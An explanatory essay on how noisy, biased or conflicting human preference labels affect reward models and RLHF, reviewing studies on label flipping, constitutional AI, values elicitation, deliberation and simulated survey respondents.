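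### What random mistakes do

Suppose that annotators would choose answer A with probability p if they made no mistakes, and that each then presses the wrong button with probability e. The recorded share of choices for A is:

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, A's recorded share is 0.68. A still has the majority, and always will if e is below 0.5 and there are enough labels. But the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

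Mistakes shrink clear preferences the most. With the same error rate, a 99% preference becomes 79%, and its score difference falls from 4.6 to 1.35. The ratio of this difference to the one for the 80% preference falls from 3.3 to 1.8. A reward model trained on these labels will rank the answers correctly but underestimate how much better the best ones are.

A developer who knows e can recover p with the correction described earlier for inconsistent annotators. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes a version of direct preference optimization that allows for a fixed rate of randomly flipped labels. But if p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the developer needs nearly four times as many labels to estimate p as precisely as they could if annotators made no mistakes. The correction also requires an estimate of e, which most datasets can't provide because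 nobody answered the same question twice.

Wu tested random errors by reversing some HH-RLHF labels before training reward models. These are the results for the smaller of two models, which had 86 million parameters:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs where the preferred answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

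When Wu reversed 16% of the labels, this model's average score difference between chosen and rejected answers halved. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33%. The formula predicts a similar effect, with the difference halving at an error rate of 22% for a pair whose true p is 0.8. Much of the lost "signal" is therefore the shrinkage that random flips should cause, which doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse. The changed preferences in the last column are more worrying because an accuracy check would hardly reveal them at low error rates.

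Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selections with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The reward model trained with half the labels reversed selected answers that were no better than randomly chosen ones, yet it gave its selections higher scores the more answers it had to choose from. It also tended to rank longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.39), so even labels that carry no information can produce a biased reward model.

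### Errors that more labels don't remove

Random mistakes cancel out because they go in different directions, but a bias that annotators share does not. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer, and its length raises its score by 1 for every annotator. About 73% of annotators will choose it, and collecting more labels will only make the developer more confident in this preference for length.

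A common reliability check can't detect a bias that all annotators share. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), annotators compared AI answers containing advertisements. The researchers repeatedly split their choices into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was about 0.97, so random error had largely averaged out. But a shared bias would appear in both halves, so it wouldn't lower this figure.

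Errors can also change the ranking if they affect some answers more than others. Pan and colleagues argue that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so one error rate can't describe a whole dataset. For example, a technical answer might win 70% of its comparisons if nobody made mistakes, and a simple one 65%. If annotators err 30% of the time when judging the technical answer but 5% of the time with the simple one, the recorded win rates are 58% and 63.5%, so the simple answer ranks higher even though every error was random.

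### One score for people who want different things

Even error-free labels can mislead when groups disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with unlimited comparisons of every pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average share of wins against the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from an answer that mentions the grant and 20% gain 20, the average gain is 3.2. But four out of five annotators choose the answer without the grant, so a reward model trained on their choices scores the answer that mentions it 1.39 lower. The choices don't show how much each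 person gained or lost, and the researchers proved that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from such choices alone.

The answer with the highest score may not be anyone's favourite. Suppose half the annotators want blunt feedback on their writing and half want gentle encouragement. Both groups rank a vague mixture of the two styles second, an evasive answer third and the other group's style last. The blunt and gentle answers each win half their comparisons on average, but the mixture wins two-thirds, so it scores highest.

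HH-RLHF contains a real conflict of this kind, because annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set separately and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, and on ordinary judgments of helpfulness.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
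|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The combined model did worse at each task than the model trained for that task. Some compromise is unavoidable if one score serves both purposes, but nobody decided that 25% was acceptable for the sake of helpfulness.

### Mistakes on close pairs

Annotators presumably make most of their mistakes when two answers are similarly good. Wu tested whether this matters by reversing 30% of the labels in three ways and counting how often the smaller reward model's preferences changed. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs changed 40% of preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs and 20% for pairs chosen at random. Wu attributes this to reward models learning mostly from close pairs.

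But Wu reversed every label in the closest group. An annotator who can't decide chooses more or less at random, which reverses only about half of them. In the formula above, an error rate of 0.5 turns any preference into an even split, while a rate of 1 turns p into 1 − p. Wu's test is therefore more like a consistent bias towards the worse of two similar answers than like hesitation.

An earlier experiment supports this distinction. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulated annotators who chose more randomly the closer two answers were. Their errors did no more harm than evenly spread errors at the same overall rate. The experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that mistakes on close pairs do most damage when they all go the same way.

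### Useful models from noisy labels

Developers can reply that RLHF has produced useful assistants despite this noise. An experiment by Gao and colleagues supports this reply. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations, using simulated labels with different error rates. Even when 45% of the labels were wrong, the trained model's answers beat the untrained version's more than half the time.

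However, the margin for error may be small. Below an error rate of 30%, each extra ten points of error lowered the model's win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the drop was 20 to 30 points. Gao and colleagues put the error rate in typical preference data at 20% to 40%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports a gradual decline. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the training labels with random ones, a reward model's average score on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 0.84 to 0.80. With half replaced, it was 0.76. Some random labels match the original by chance, so this is a milder test than reversing the same number. Scores on safety questions fell little unless all the labels were random, probably because many of the answers differ clearly.

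The reply therefore holds for tasks where most people would recognise the better answer if they paid attention, such as choosing an accurate summary over an inaccurate one, or a refusal to help with an obvious crime over detailed instructions for committing it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences about clear differences in quality. Errors in these cases are mostly slips, and with enough labels the correct choices will outnumber them.

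Whether people's choices between AI answers are sound enough to train on remains untested for contested values. Gao and colleagues treated one reward model's scores as the truth, so their simulation had no groups with opposed values and no bias shared by all annotators. Wu's standard was a reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, which would contain any bias those annotators shared. Testing contested values would require finding out what people in each group consistently prefer, over time and across wordings, and then checking whether the trained model's answers suit them, which none of these studies did. Good results on summaries are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how people want it to discuss abortion or comfort someone who is grieving.

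## Do methods that ask people for something else avoid these problems?

Developers can learn about contested values without relying on choices between answers. They can ask people which principles an AI should follow, why they made a choice, or what they think after discussing an issue with others. Some philosophers want developers to ask what a good assistant would do, rather than what people prefer. Some researchers have replaced human respondents with language models.

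Most of these methods remove one weakness of preference labels but keep others. For example, written principles avoid relying on how an annotator feels about a particular pair of answers, but still rely on how people understand them. Researchers also have much more evidence about what participants think of these methods than about the models trained with them.

### Do choices show what people value?

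Several motives can explain the same choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that infers that the patient wants good explanations will recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that infers that the patient wants a family doctor will recommend only family doctors.

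The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The user might, for example, always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is fair and uses informal language. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal agent that is fair. Predicting the agent that avoids harm counts as following the deeper value.

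Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the deeper value 30% of the time on average, and all nine scored below the 50% that guessing would give. Showing them 40 examples helped no more than showing them 5. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

Preference data may still contain information about values. The examples fit both explanations equally well, so nobody could tell from them alone which one was right. The 30% shows how models interpret such ambiguous choices, which they mostly attribute to style. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case. In ordinary data, some people would choose the harmless, informal agent, and those choices would separate the two explanations. The models also saw the choices in a prompt and weren't trained on them.

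There is no human score to compare with the 30%. People predicted a user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so they didn't have to infer it from earlier choices. Models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. Inferring values from choices is the hard part, which is a good reason to ask people about their values directly.

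### Writing the principles down

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human comparisons with a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model uses the principles to choose one answer from each pair, and developers train on its choices. The method relies on the model interpreting each principle as its writers meant it, rather than on annotators having a consistent preference about each pair.

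*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than crowd workers' choices. OpenAI also has a written standard, the Model Spec, which it describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

To let the public write the principles, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 Americans. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, 275 remained. Software then divided the voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score:

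consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. Suppose the larger group has two-thirds of the voters, and 95% of that group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Then 83% of all voters agree, but the statement scores only 0.57 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is fair, but the formula stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one.

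The results still depend on wording. The researchers turned "AI should be respectful" into an instruction to choose the *most* respectful answer, which is a stronger requirement. Someone who voted for the original might not want an assistant to choose politeness over frankness every time. Vague statements also win agreement more easily, because people can agree with them while meaning different things. One principle in the public constitution, for example, is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Vagueness may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes.

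They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The models performed about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and the public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But despite being trained on the public's principles, it matched the answers of Americans across the political spectrum two to three percentage points less closely than the other model did on political survey questions. This was probably because it declined to answer more often. Both models also learned from the same human comparisons about helpfulness, so the method replaced only some of the human labels.

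Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested this by training a model on Anthropic's 58 principles. For each principle, a separate model then judged whether the trained model or the original gave the better answer. The trained model's answer was rated better in only 45.5% of comparisons across all the principles, including 63% of those on avoiding aggression and 25% of those on putting humanity first. The trained model did become safer, resisting 58% of jailbreaks compared with 45% before training. The models had 8 billion parameters, and the judge was no larger, so the result may not apply to leading models. But it shows that training a model on a principle can make it follow that principle less well.

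Kyrychenko and colleagues also had a model apply 185 principles to 1,800 pairs of answers that people had already judged. Its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time on average. Positively worded principles had 27% higher odds of matching, which would raise a 56% match rate to about 62%. But most of the positive principles differed from the negative ones in content as well as wording, so framing may not explain the difference. One of the best-matching principles for helpfulness was to choose "the better answer" (68.5%), which doesn't specify what makes an answer better.

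In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked sets of four answers, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model agreed with the participants about 80% of the time, with more disagreement over politics, sexual content and conspiracy theories. The model had already learned from human preference data, so the agreement may not be due entirely to the written rules. OpenAI changed some rules in response to disagreements but didn't ask the participants whether the new wording matched what they had meant.

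### Asking for the reasons behind a choice

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people for reasons instead of rules. Each of their 500 American participants chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. GPT-4 interviewed participants about how the chatbot should respond and what they pay attention to in similar situations. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own lives. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card might be about helping someone make their own decision, and another about finding them an older person to talk to.

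Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. They called the result a moral graph, and it had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, both judgments count towards C, so a value can rank highly even if few people proposed it.

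In the abortion case, women who had considered an abortion mentioned one value more often than any other. That value rose towards the top under this method but slipped slightly when the researchers only counted votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that researchers can use the graph to identify relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance. This is a single example, though, and the value came up in only 22% of 60 conversations.

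Most participants felt well represented (89.1%) and thought their own value had ended up in a fair position (89%), even when others had judged another value wiser. The method also scored higher than the voting used in Collective Constitutional AI on every question about legitimacy. However, the researchers didn't test whether the same person would produce the same card a month later.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values seem plausible, so participants may have been responding to a persuasive story instead of comparing the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on how easily a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would give half the participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If most of them also said this person had become wiser, the arrow would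 reflect the story more than the values.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards apply to new situations. Participants selected cards written for their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. But it could also mean that the cards are too general to fit advice about abortion any better than advice about homework.

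*CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), collected reasons alongside preferences. About 1,000 people ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. The data cover 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some of which conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the relevant Islamic context.

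A choice between two answers would have hidden this conflict. To test whether the criteria predicted choices, Hitzig and colleagues scored new answers and showed them to 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer just over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, for about 75% of pairs, because averaging removes much of the inconsistency and disagreement between individuals.

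They also made a shorter version of the data, which kept at most four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt and predicted choices about as well as the full version. A developer who looked only at accuracy might therefore conclude that the minority's criteria were unnecessary. Those criteria add little when predicting what most people choose, but they show who would be unhappy with that choice.

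Both methods assume that people know their own reasons. The experiments on swapped choices showed that people often give reasons for a choice they didn't make. Stated criteria are therefore most useful when researchers also check that the criteria predict choices, as Hitzig and colleagues did. Neither team has reported training a model on these reasons and comparing it with one trained on ordinary labels.

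### Does discussion make judgments more stable?

People who have heard the arguments might give answers they are less likely to change later. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses balanced briefing materials in small groups, and then answers the questionnaire again. In 2019, about 500 American voters did this over a long weekend at an event called America in One Room. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most.

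That shows discussion changes people's answers, but not that the new answers are more stable. To test stability, researchers would have to question the participants twice more after the event and check whether their answers changed less often between those two rounds than the answers of a group that had no discussion. A good discussion could even make answers less stable, if people with simple views came to see that both sides had a point.

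Language models can also run the discussion. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system that reads each group member's opinion, drafts a statement the whole group might accept, and revises it after members criticize it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and their views tended to converge. This is useful for a developer who needs one policy for everyone. But people may converge because they have learned something, because they want to agree with the group, or because the AI phrased one side's case more attractively.

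Some evidence suggests that judging cases a second time helps, even without discussion. In the experiments described earlier, people became more consistent when they judged pairs of equivalent moral cases again. Consistency here means that their answers fit together, which is different from giving the same answers a month later.

OpenAI notes that participants in its study judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and suggests giving participants more context and time. This would cost more and might change who takes part. Li warns that participatory methods can worsen existing inequalities, because the results depend on which communities have the means to organise and express their values.

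### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think alignment research has the wrong target. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate these standards. Their argument relies on four claims:

1. People don't simply choose whatever satisfies their preferences best, even allowing for random mistakes.
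2. A single score can't represent preferences between options that people find impossible to compare.
3. People construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, and a bare choice doesn't reveal these.
4. Preferences change over time and between situations, so it is unclear which ones an AI should satisfy.

Evidence on framing and present bias supports the claim that people's mistakes aren't just random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating many of these mistakes as sensible shortcuts that people take because they have limited time and attention. A system could then give more weight to choices that someone thought about for longer. This approach is more principled than a long list of biases, but the developer still has to decide which choices count as mistakes.

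To illustrate incomparable options, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democracy where they might fall into poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. This person may not know which is better, but that doesn't mean the options are equally good. If both had the same score, adding $1,000 to one would make it the better choice, but the person would probably still be undecided. Some experiments suggest that such cases are common. Li cites a 2019 study in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference couldn't explain.

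There is also fairly good evidence that people construct their preferences when asked, at least on unfamiliar questions such as the dilemmas that produced preference reversals. The claim that preferences change holds for particular judgments, but less well for broad values, which mostly change slowly in adults.

A defender of preferences could accept most of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that scores are useful because they are compact, and they accept learning from scores for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. The defender could also say that an AI should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had time to think, which is close to giving more weight to considered choices. The two sides would still disagree about someone whose informed preference is to harm others. An AI that follows agreed standards has a reason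 to refuse, while one that only satisfies preferences has a reason to refuse only if other people's preferences outweigh this one.

Finding out what the standards are is a harder problem. Professions such as nursing have established norms, but a chatbot that comforts people at night does not. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the ideal role for an AI in therapy may differ from that of a human therapist. Someone therefore has to ask people what the norms should be, and their answers may depend on how the question is worded or change a week later.

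Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that annotators already apply norms. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises their view, an annotator who picks an answer is judging whether it meets certain criteria rather than reporting what the eventual user would prefer. This is plausible, because annotators usually work from instructions. But if it is right, the inconsistent labels in the previous section were already judgments about norms, and describing them that way won't make them more consistent. People might be more consistent when asked "Is this what a good assistant would say?" than when asked which answer they prefer. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions twice.

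### Replacing people with language models

A developer who finds people inconsistent and expensive to survey might instead ask a language model what they would say. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *"Correct answers" from the psychology of artificial intelligence*, tried this with 14 studies from Many Labs 2. They ran each study about 1,000 times on GPT-3.5, treating each run as a participant.

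They could analyse only eight of the studies, because in the other six GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time to a central question. Those six included the trolley problem and the shopping problem, on which people disagree. Of the eight remaining effects, GPT-3.5 reproduced three that the original studies had found. Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the same eight with people, so the difference is small. The sizes of the effects were much further off:

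| Effect | People in Many Labs 2 (d) | GPT-3.5 (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A high-priced item from a cheap category seems a more generous gift than a low-priced item from an expensive category | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| Being unprepared for class seems to make being called on more likely | 0.18 | −2.49 |
| A passage that calls people "consumers" lowers trust in them | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The last effect had the right size, but in GPT-3.5's case it wasn't statistically significant.

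When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about politics, it identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it identified as liberal in 99.3%. Its answers hardly varied within either order, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a retest that kept the order the same. Consistency is good evidence of a real opinion in a person, who could have answered differently, but in a model it may only show that the prompt was the same.

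GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models may imitate people better. But in the survey tests described earlier, newer models still imitated people from particular countries poorly. Simulated respondents could help researchers find confusing questions before a survey begins. Replacing people with them adds the assumption that a model's answers vary in the same way people's do, and a developer can check that only by asking people.

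### Asking better questions

Some problems need only a better questionnaire. Suppose 73% of annotators choose answer A when it appears on the left, but 50% do when it appears on the right. In the Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to score differences of 1 and 0, so:

- preference for A + push from being on the left = 1
- preference for A − push from being on the left = 0

The solution is a preference of 0.5 and a push of 0.5, as long as position matters equally for both answers. Developers can therefore correct for order at no extra cost by showing each pair in one order to some people and in the reverse order to others. This doesn't work for two descriptions of the same outcome, as in the disease problem, because there is no reason to assume that their effects are equal and opposite.

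An "unsure" option can separate weak opinions from firm ones, but only if the next step uses that information. Huang and colleagues offered the option, yet their consensus score counts only the people who agree. If 60% of voters agree with a statement, it gets the same score whether the other 40% reject it or are unsure, although in the second case it might only need clearer wording.

Reward models can also represent disagreement among annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. The range is wide when annotators seem to have judged an answer by conflicting criteria. Ranking answers by the low end of the range made the model less likely to prefer harmful ones. The developer still has to decide how cautious to be, but does so explicitly.

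The missing experiment on repeated questions is simple. A developer could build two datasets of 10,000 labels each, one with a single label for each of 10,000 pairs, and the other with two labels from the same person, a week apart, for each of 5,000 pairs. The second dataset covers half as many pairs but shows which labels people repeat. Training a reward model on each dataset, and testing both models on choices that people had made consistently, would show whether the extra reliability is worth the lost variety.
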